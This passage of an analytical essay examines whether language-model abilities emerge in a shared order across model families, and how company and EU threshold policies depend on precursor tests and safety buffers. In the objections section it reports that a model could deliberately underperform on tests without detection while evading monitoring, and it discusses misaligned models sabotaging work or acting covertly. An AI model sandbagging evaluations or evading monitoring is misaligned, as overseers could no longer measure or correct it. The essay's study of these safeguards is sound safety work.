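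Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the formula to 30 families and 12 benchmarks. Given only the smallest model of a new family, it predicted the larger models' scores about as well as the competing formulas or better. This doesn't prove that the rates are the same, because with so few models per family, a formula with separate rates would partly fit noise and could predict worse even if it were closer to the truth.

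The best version had three skills, which the researchers named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Knowledge, which covers common sense and school science, seemed to depend more on compute and less on the family than the other two. On some benchmarks, giving every family the same starting level produced similar errors, so a single order may be roughly right for those benchmarks.

*Sloth* also suggests that inversions could come from how developers divide compute between model size and training text, rather than from differences in efficiency. Reasoning depended mostly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and tokens. A developer who trains a small model for a long time should therefore get more knowledge relative to reasoning than one who spends the same compute on a large model with less text. As compute grows, their model families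 could pass a reasoning test and a knowledge test in opposite orders, even with the same data and the same fixed advantages.

### Abilities at a common loss

Researchers can remove differences in efficiency from the comparison by matching models on pretraining loss instead of compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or the number of tokens they were trained on.

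Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start, but scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of them.

If scores depend only on loss, abilities must emerge in the same order in models of every size, and the order within a run must match the order across sizes. That rules out cases like the earlier one of Morse code and story characters, at least among these benchmarks. But the benchmarks share a threshold of 2.2, so it doesn't show whether models improve first on exam questions or word problems. The threshold also marks where scores start to rise, and some benchmarks might reach 50% before others.

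The result is weak evidence about models from different companies, because a model's loss depends on its tokenizer and training text. A loss of 2.2 in one family isn't equivalent to 2.2 in another. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared models' losses on their training text with their losses on other text and on tasks. Changing the model size, tokenizer or optimiser settings, or replacing a Transformer with Mamba, had little effect on the relation between these losses, but changing the pretraining data altered it.

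In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) adopt a strong version of this as a working assumption: models with the same data and the same loss have the same capabilities. They also found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Of the settings they tried at random, 7.9% brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If their assumption holds, a badly tuned model would gain its abilities late but in the usual order, and differences in order would come mainly from the data.

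### Tasks that don't follow the trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped late, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend.

This is a bigger problem for predicting when an ability will emerge than for predicting which will emerge first. Late jumps don't affect the order, but scores that rise and fall can cross the threshold several times, and a task with no trend has no clear place in the order. A complete ranking of 46 tasks by emergence would therefore be partly arbitrary even for one family.

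Comparing the efficiency of two families trained on different data also requires measuring their loss on a common text, and the choice of text can change which family looks more efficient. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that models trained on the RedPajama corpus looked better than models trained on another corpus, C4, when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models looked better. But as long as a family's loss falls on both texts as it improves, switching texts changes only the loss at which the family passes each task, not the order in which it passes them.

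Differences in testing can look like differences between families. Two studies that shared several training corpora had ten tasks in common, and three of those tasks showed clearly different trends between them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other. Differences between the studies included the number of answer options they gave models.

### Training on the test task

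A developer can prepare a model for a kind of test without training it on the test questions, for instance by adding other multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, argue that much of the apparent difference between families comes from such preparation. They don't regard it as cheating, and they think it is probably impossible to prevent.

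They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted the formula

A = a · max(0, log C − c) + dN + r.

Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log compute reaches the emergence point, then rises linearly with log compute. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 had an advantage over older ones of about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

To correct for differences in preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same further training before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test, and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them disappeared.

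This alone doesn't show that preparation caused the gap, so the researchers also tried to reproduce it. They gave the extra training to some copies of the older models and not to others, which produced an advantage much like that of the newer models. Training both groups further removed it. In another experiment, they changed the format of two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer and older models did equally well in the usual format, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer. When the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models did better, evidently because they were better at handling multiple-choice tests rather than better informed.

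Before the correction, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2 at every level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Individual models still moved in the rankings, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU.

Among the older models, scores on MMLU began to rise at around 10²² operations, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B. Training on 64,000 examples lowered this emergence point to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the compute of Pythia 410M. The jump in scores also became more gradual, and a straight line in log compute now explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. Scoring by the probabilities of the options had not removed the jump, so the choice of metric doesn't account for it.

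In terms of the earlier table, 64,000 examples gave MMLU a multiplier of about 17. A developer who adds multiple-choice questions but no mathematics could therefore move MMLU ahead of many other benchmarks in the order of emergence, though the knowledge it tests would not move nearly as much.

Whether to correct for preparation depends on the purpose. Uncorrected scores show what a model can do now, and a model that has practised word problems really is better at them. Corrected scores show what it could do after a little more training, and on these two benchmarks they support the view that families differ mainly in efficiency. But the correction trains every model on the same data, so it also removes any real differences that such data can erase. It also requires suitable training examples, which many abilities lack.

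### Code and web text

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the design choices behind 92 open base models to predict their scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding these choices to model size and training tokens reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the average error fell from 8.1 to 6.9 percentage points, so most of the predictive power still came from scale. Among the other choices, data mattered more than architectural details.

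Models with more than about 20–25% code in their training data tended to do better on HumanEval but worse on several language tests. Changing the share of code can reverse the order in which two abilities emerge more easily than a general gain in efficiency can, because it moves one ability earlier and the other later. We would expect this from the quantization model.

Developers who use a lot of code may differ in other ways, so Liu, Bertsch and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of the same corpus. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% was best for language and programming together. A similar test with web text mostly agreed with the survey, in which models trained on more web text did worse on TruthfulQA. The experiment shows that changing the data can improve some abilities while worsening others.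 It doesn't show how many pairs of abilities change order, because each model trained on only 10 billion tokens and the researchers mostly measured loss on the tasks. The best available evidence on order changes is still the comparison between single runs of Amber and Crystal.

### Post-training

Post-training also affects abilities unevenly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, defined as the score that 98% of models with that compute fall below. Base models were already close to this limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on hard competition mathematics and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, so post-training made a large difference on those two.

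The limit barely changed from one generation of models to the next on four of the six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the limit at 10²⁴ operations is 54% for mathematics, 54% for a test of reasoning about stories and 56% for MMLU-Pro. Of these three, only the mathematics limit has been moving much, so earlier models with that compute probably passed 50% on the other two first, and later ones may pass it in mathematics first. These limits are for the whole field, so they don't establish the order in any single family, but they suggest that a shared order can change over time.

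Several experiments vary the post-training but keep the base model the same. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher". *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared students trained on step-by-step reasoning with students trained on ordinary instructions and answers. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters beat an instruction-tuned model with 14 billion, so training on reasoning reduced the model size needed to reach that level.

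The same experiment also varied the subject matter of the training data. From 3 billion parameters upwards, students that learned reasoning mainly from mathematics did better at mathematics than students trained on general reasoning data. They did worse on general questions, especially at small sizes, and had only partly caught up at 14 billion. As size increases, the mathematics students could therefore pass a given threshold in mathematics first and the other students could pass it on general questions first, even though both groups started from the same base models.

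The training method matters as well as the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) describes training Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone with either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. The models trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the fine-tuned ones often lost general abilities. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a similar contrast. After fine-tuning on mathematics, some skills rose sharply and others fell below their original level. Reinforcement learning kept the skills in better balance, although the gains outside mathematics were limited.

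Fine-tuning on a narrow subject thus seems more likely to disturb the order than reinforcement learning on the same subject. Losing a skill doesn't change when a model first had it, but it does change the order across releases, because the released model lacks the skill. Reinforcement learning could still make a model's abilities uneven if a company applied it mostly to one kind of work. That may partly explain "Claudiness", the pattern of strong agentic performance and weaker mathematics that Epoch AI found in Anthropic's models.

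A model distilled from another doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's weaknesses. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored only 42.5% on IFEval and 19.1% on school mathematics in several languages. According to *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model of the same size kept most of its earlier abilities after training on a small number of QwQ's solutions. Models that two companies distil from the same teacher could therefore have different strengths and weaknesses if the companies start from different base models.

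Distillation may also give a model new abilities more readily than reinforcement learning does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by whether they could solve a problem at least once in many attempts. The distilled version solved more problems than the base model however many attempts each had. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach, while distillation adds new ones. If so, reinforcement learning would make abilities that were nearly present appear sooner, while distillation could let a student model skip ahead to abilities its own pretraining hadn't prepared it for. The result concerns small models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much heavier reinforcement learning used to train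 current systems.

These experiments measure only a few broad abilities after training, at one or a few model sizes, so none of them gives a full emergence order. To count inversions, researchers would have to vary only the post-training of one base family and, for each recipe, find the smallest model that passes each of many tasks.

### Reasoning at answer time

A model can also do better on the same task if it reasons at length or makes several attempts. Ruan and colleagues examined two such techniques on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They prompted models to write out their reasoning, and they took the most common of five reasoned answers. The benefit of written reasoning grew more steeply with ability than the benefit of the extra answers. It was also larger for models strong in general knowledge and programming than for models whose strength was common sense. Families with different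 profiles would therefore gain different amounts from the same technique, which could move word problems further forward in the order of emergence for one family than for another.

Allowing more attempts can change which tasks rank as easier, even for a single model. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model has a 30% chance on every puzzle in one set, while in a second set it has a 90% chance on half the puzzles and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per puzzle, it would solve on average 30% of the first set and 45% of the second. With ten attempts, it would solve about 97% of the first and 50% of the second.

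| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every puzzle | 30% | 97% |
| 90% chance on half, none on the rest | 45% | 50% |

The model scores higher on the second set with one attempt, but with ten it solves nearly all of the first set and has hardly improved on the second. Maia Polo and colleagues used the same formula, with a separate probability for each question, to predict how scores on a mathematics benchmark rise with more attempts for models in the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families. The gains depend on how a model's chances of success vary across the questions, which an average score doesn't show.

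This reordering needn't create differences between families. If two families have the same chance of answering each question correctly at each stage, allowing ten attempts will change the order of the two sets in the same way for both. An inversion appears when one company allows ten attempts and another allows one, and it disappears when both allow the same number.

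## Where safety policies assume an order

Companies and regulators already rely on emergence orders, though their policies rarely use the term. Under a threshold policy, a developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it or for signs that it is near, and adds safeguards when the tests come out positive. Anthropic (2026) calls such policies "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Safeguards take time to build, so the tests have to come out positive before the danger arrives. Anyone writing such a policy therefore has to assume something about which abilities appear first.

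Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What AI systems could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Maintain at least its present protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests |
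| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Sabotage by misaligned systems (ones with goals their developers didn't intend) | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
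| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, among other measures |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" level, which calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which calls for them during development too. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar "critical capability levels".

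### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's original 2023 policy tied capability levels to fixed sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. The company could not train or deploy a model beyond a given level until the matching safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 ended this arrangement in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research.

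Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the unconditional plans include keeping at least the present protections at both weapons thresholds. Anthropic also promises to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

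Anthropic had three reasons for the rewrite. The higher safeguards might be impossible for a single company to achieve, governments had moved slowly, and the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come close to some of the thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them. It added the safeguards anyway as a precaution. But because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

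The threshold for automated research has been especially hard to define. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities progress twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

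Even with that definition, informed people disagreed about whether the threshold had been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found it "plausible" that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models.

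### Warning signs and safety buffers

A precursor capability is a useful warning only if it appears early enough. Anthropic's first policy set a safety buffer of six times the effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The policy required the company to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold.

In the worst case, a model falls just short of showing the warning sign at one test and isn't tested again until it has had four times the effective compute. If the dangerous capability needs six times as much compute as the warning sign, the model still lacks it at the second test, and the developer can scale up by another factor of 1.5 before the safeguards have to be ready. If the true gap is only threefold, the model already has the dangerous capability when the test first detects the warning sign.

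The ordering claim is therefore that the dangerous capability emerges at more than four times the effective compute of its precursor. This is a stronger claim than that the precursor comes first. Two families could learn every task in the same order, with a rank correlation of 1, even if the compute gap between the same two tasks was sixfold in one family and twofold in the other. The correlation of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found does not measure the size of these gaps.

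The claim has to hold only within the developer's own family. However, the developer estimates the gap from its earlier models and applies it to a new one. If the new model has a different training recipe, it belongs to a different family for this purpose, so even a developer that looks only at its own models relies on some agreement between recipes.

Anthropic gave up the sixfold figure in October 2024. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before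 the rewrite, the question was whether a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which still requires some estimate of the distance.

In 2024 the company also stopped treating a certain level of autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and keep itself running, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It decided that this level did not warrant them and made it a "checkpoint" instead, which prompts further tests and faster preparation.

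Version 3.4 contains no numerical buffer. Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with milder safeguards. In the meantime, it can act if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, and in November it acted because it expected one. Such a forecast doesn't require abilities to emerge in a fixed order, but it gives outsiders less to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

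Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework still uses a buffer. Its "early warning evaluations" have alert thresholds set below the critical level, so that an alert should come before a model becomes dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. This approach again assumes that the time between reaching the alert threshold and reaching the critical level is longer than the interval between tests.

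### Easier tasks that rule out harder ones

Testing directly for a dangerous capability can be slow, expensive or unsafe, so developers often use an easier task as a proxy. If a model can't do the easier task, they conclude that it can't do the dangerous one. This inference requires that every model with the dangerous capability can also do the easier task, so the ability to do the easier task must emerge before the dangerous capability or at the same time.

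Anthropic used this reasoning in its February 2026 risk report, arguing that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low because its models could not replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found both the evidence and the reasoning insufficient, concluding, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out the entry-level threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

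A proxy test is informative mainly when a model fails it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, because a model may answer questions about laboratory work without being able to guide someone through it. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

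A failure on the proxy also has to reflect the model's full ability, which testers may not have drawn out. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. The order of two tasks can depend on how many attempts a model gets, so a proxy that comes first under one testing method may come second under another.

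OpenAI's framework routinely uses proxies. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated tests with preset indicator scores. If a model reaches an indicator score, OpenAI can investigate with slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour). This approach assumes that a model reaches the indicator score no later than the capability threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but for now the company tests only for automated AI research, as a proxy for the rest. Anthropic says AI research "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" and is easier to assess. When it first added an AI research threshold in 2024, it suggested that the threshold could also serve as an early warning for other fields. The policy therefore assumes that models will be able to automate AI research before, or at the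 same time as, other fields such as weapons research. This is plausible for a company that concentrates on code, but less obviously true for one that trains its models mainly on scientific data.

Sabotage calls for a different kind of proxy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts its argument about misaligned systems with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model can't carry out sabotage that depends on secrecy unless it can act unnoticed. Because the easier ability is part of the dangerous one, this order is more secure than one based on difficulty alone. The company lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the argument's limitations.

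When a developer tests only its own models, the proxy needs to appear before the capability it stands for in that model family alone. If a regulator or an industry body gives every developer the same proxy test, that order must hold in all of their model families. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry avoid this problem by asking each developer for a strong argument that its systems are safe, without prescribing the tests.

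### When a more general model needs new tests

Fully testing every new version would take a lot of work, so companies concentrate on models that seem more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse any newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. OpenAI applies its framework to new or updated systems that could plausibly reach a threshold its safeguards don't already cover. Google DeepMind looks for meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

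None of these conditions specifies a benchmark or a score, but general benchmarks are among the easiest ways to judge whether one model is more capable than another. If a company uses them to decide that a model doesn't need full testing, it assumes that no dangerous capability rises much unless general ability does. In terms of order, it assumes that a dangerous capability the analysed model lacked won't emerge in a new version until that version is better in general.

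The assumed order has to hold within a model family, and also across updates that barely change the family's average score. It is difficult to ensure this when a small update adds training in one field. The order would always hold if all capabilities depended on a single general ability scale, such as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch's data show that models with similar scores can have quite different strengths.

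Anthropic has a separate rule for models it uses internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. This rule is based on the risks themselves, so it doesn't assume that they rise with general ability. But the company still has to notice the increase, and a general benchmark may prompt it to look.

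An outsider might use a general score from one company's models to decide when another company should test for biological risk. This would work only if the dangerous capability emerged at roughly the same general score across model families, regardless of how the models were trained, or at least never at a lower score than in the first company's models.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lets a developer skip the usual independent external evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model.

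The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works. It may then treat its new model as similarly safe if three conditions hold:

- It foresees no materially different ways in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
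- It knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The benchmark condition concerns the order of models rather than tasks. It assumes that if a model does not beat another on any of the chosen benchmarks, it is not better at the dangerous task either. If models differed only along a single scale of ability, one accurate benchmark would be enough to compare them, but if they differ in several abilities, the comparison depends on which benchmarks are chosen.

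In the multidimensional formula from item response theory, a model that is no better than another on any of a set of benchmarks can't be better at a dangerous task if the task's demands can be made up by adding together the benchmarks' demands in some proportion. Suppose one benchmark draws equally on language and code, and another draws twice as much on language as on code. Adding their demands together gives the demands of a task that draws on language and code in a ratio of three to two, so the guarantee covers that task. It doesn't cover a task that draws on code alone, because both benchmarks also draw on language, and a model could be weaker on both benchmarks but stronger on that task.

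When a developer compares two of its own models, the claim has to hold within one family. A developer can also use another company's model as the reference if it has all the necessary information about that model, including its parameters. The claim then has to hold across families. The condition about known differences offers some protection, since an unusual architecture or training method could count against the exemption. But a developer can apply that condition only if it recognises that a difference matters.

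### Training compute

The simplest trigger is training compute, which can be estimated without testing the model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission and has extra duties, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks.

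The presumption uses compute as a first filter, but the underlying concern is capability. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

The filter can catch every dangerous model by itself only if no family gains a dangerous capability with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. This has to hold even for the family with the most efficient recipe, so knowing the average emergence point, or the order in which a typical family gains its abilities, isn't enough. A developer that needs a tenth of the usual compute could reach a capability at 10²⁴ operations that others reach at 10²⁵.

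Compute can also trigger tests within one family, as Anthropic's fourfold rule did. This assumes that little of importance changes between tests, which is easier to satisfy than the assumption behind a fixed limit for every developer. The rule also set a time limit between tests, to catch improvements from post-training. Anthropic extended it from three months to six in 2024, after finding that the shorter interval led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

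### A standard list of precursors

Each company currently chooses its own warning signs. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose a common system that would divide each high-impact capability into precursory capabilities, steps causally linked to the final one, and group these into zones by how close they are to a red line. A developer that found a precursory capability in internal tests would immediately report it to a government AI safety institute, before releasing the model. The institutes would share the information with one another and protect it more strictly as the capability approached the red line.

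In a follow-up, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), Pistillo argues that standards bodies should draw up the list of precursors so that company policies could all refer to the same one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could start by seeking agreement among the leading developers. Policies would then be easier to compare, and an institute that saw the same precursor in two companies' models would know that both had taken the same step.

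The proposal requires only a partial order to hold across families. The list for autonomous cyber operations might include finding a weakness in a program, exploiting it and moving between machines. In every family, each must emerge no later than the capability for autonomous cyber operations, but they could emerge in any order among themselves.

If one capability is a true prerequisite for another, it will still come first when a developer changes the data or the optimiser, whereas an order based only on which tasks are easier may not hold. To establish that a capability is a prerequisite, a standards body would need experiments that remove it, as well as records of which capability came first.

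Dividing the steps into standard zones also assumes that all models learn them in roughly the same order, because a zone close to the red line implies that a model has little left to learn. If one company's model first learned to move between machines and another's first learned to find weaknesses, each would have taken one of the three steps, but a fixed scheme could place them in different zones.

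## What a different order would do to threshold policies

A precursor test gives useful warning of a dangerous capability only if four things are true:

1. The danger has a precursor that testers can measure.
2. The precursor emerges before the danger does.
3. The gap between the two is longer than the time between tests.
4. All this holds for the next model, and for other developers' models if they use the same test.

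The warning fails if the capabilities emerge in reverse order, if the gap between them is too narrow, or if the test is bad. If each of the four premises had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 66% chance that all of them were true. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that developers have no good grounds for relying on such warnings, and that test results should not be the only trigger for precautions.

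### Objections and replies

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer who used the original result as a precursor test would have concluded that the model lacked the precursor.

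A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

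For misuse, testers don't need to find everything a model can do, only more than an attacker could get out of it. They have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle, but they think current tests fall short of that standard, and the advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. The argument doesn't work for a misaligned model acting on its own, which may use its abilities better than any tester can.

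Barnett and Thiergart write that "capabilities don't necessarily emerge in a predictable sequence". A precursor and the dangerous capability it is meant to warn of could emerge together if the same change in training causes both, or if a better way of using the model brings out both. A model that has only some of the skills for an attack might also pick up the rest from material it reads while attempting it.

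Pistillo's definition of precursors avoids part of this problem. It limits them to "but for" skills, without which the dangerous action is impossible. Such skills can't emerge after the danger, but they can emerge at the same time, which would leave no warning. It is also hard to establish that a skill is indispensable, because there may be another way to do the task. A burglar who can't pick locks, for example, could use a stolen key. Some of Liu and colleagues' composite tasks emerged before their components, though the design of the tests may explain this.

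Even when the precursor comes first, the gap may be smaller than the developer expects, and the dangerous capability can then emerge between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart add that better algorithms or post-training can carry a model across the gap without more compute. More frequent testing works well when the gap is only narrow. Forecasts from a model's internal signals might help one day, but so far they work only for copying in very small models. A missed warning matters less for misuse, because a company that finds a dangerous capability in a finished model can decline to release it. A misaligned model, however, could do harm during training or internal use.

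No test of past models can rule out a breakthrough that bypasses the usual sequence. Barnett and Thiergart focus mainly on one developer's successive models, but one of their examples applies equally to differences between developers. They suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. If only one company used such data, a biology test calibrated on its competitors' models would be a poor guide to what its own models could do.

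The order in which skills emerge correlates at 0.81 on average across four open model families, even though they were trained on different mixtures of prose and code. A completely different order therefore seems unlikely among developers who train similar models on similar text. But this is weak evidence about a model with unusual training data, and the study didn't include any dangerous skills.

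Barnett and Thiergart argue convincingly that nobody can guarantee a warning. They don't estimate how often warnings would fail, which a developer needs to know to choose between an imperfect warning and none.

### Three families on one scale

In this invented example, three companies use the same written exam on software flaws to screen for the danger that a model could break into well-defended networks without help. Each company gives its models the exam every 5 points on a general capability index (at 135, 140, 145 and so on).

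| Family | Passes the exam from | Dangerous from | First alert | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 152 | 140 | 12 points |
| B | 151 | 144 | 155 | 11 points too late |
| C | 146 | 149 | 150 | 1 point too late |

The policy works as intended for Family A. In Family C the order is the same, but the models learn both to pass the written exam and to carry out long intrusions between one test and the next. Family B's developer trained its models heavily on operating computers, so they could carry out long intrusions before they could pass the exam. They fail the exam at 145 and again at 150, and each time the company concludes they are safe, although they have been dangerous since 144.

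If the companies tested at every point instead, Family C, where the gap is narrow, would get 3 points of warning. Family B's alert would still come 7 points too late, because more frequent tests don't help when the order is reversed.

### How faster progress shortens the warning

Models cross a given gap in less time when they improve faster. In the worst case, the precursor emerges just after a test, and the warning lasts

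W = g/v − T,

where g is the size of the gap, v is the speed of progress and T is the time between tests. If W is negative, the danger can emerge before the alert.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Working with a colleague at METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

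Suppose a precursor and a danger are 0.03 apart in loss, and the company tests every three months. At the old speed, its models take 16 months to cross the gap, which leaves at least 13 months of warning. At the new speed, they take about ten weeks, and the danger can emerge three weeks before the alert, even though the precursor still comes first.

The real effect on warning times is probably smaller than sevenfold. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of model capability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. The new speed also may not last. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then collected two years of research gains at once. Even a temporary burst can carry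 models across a gap before the safeguards are ready.

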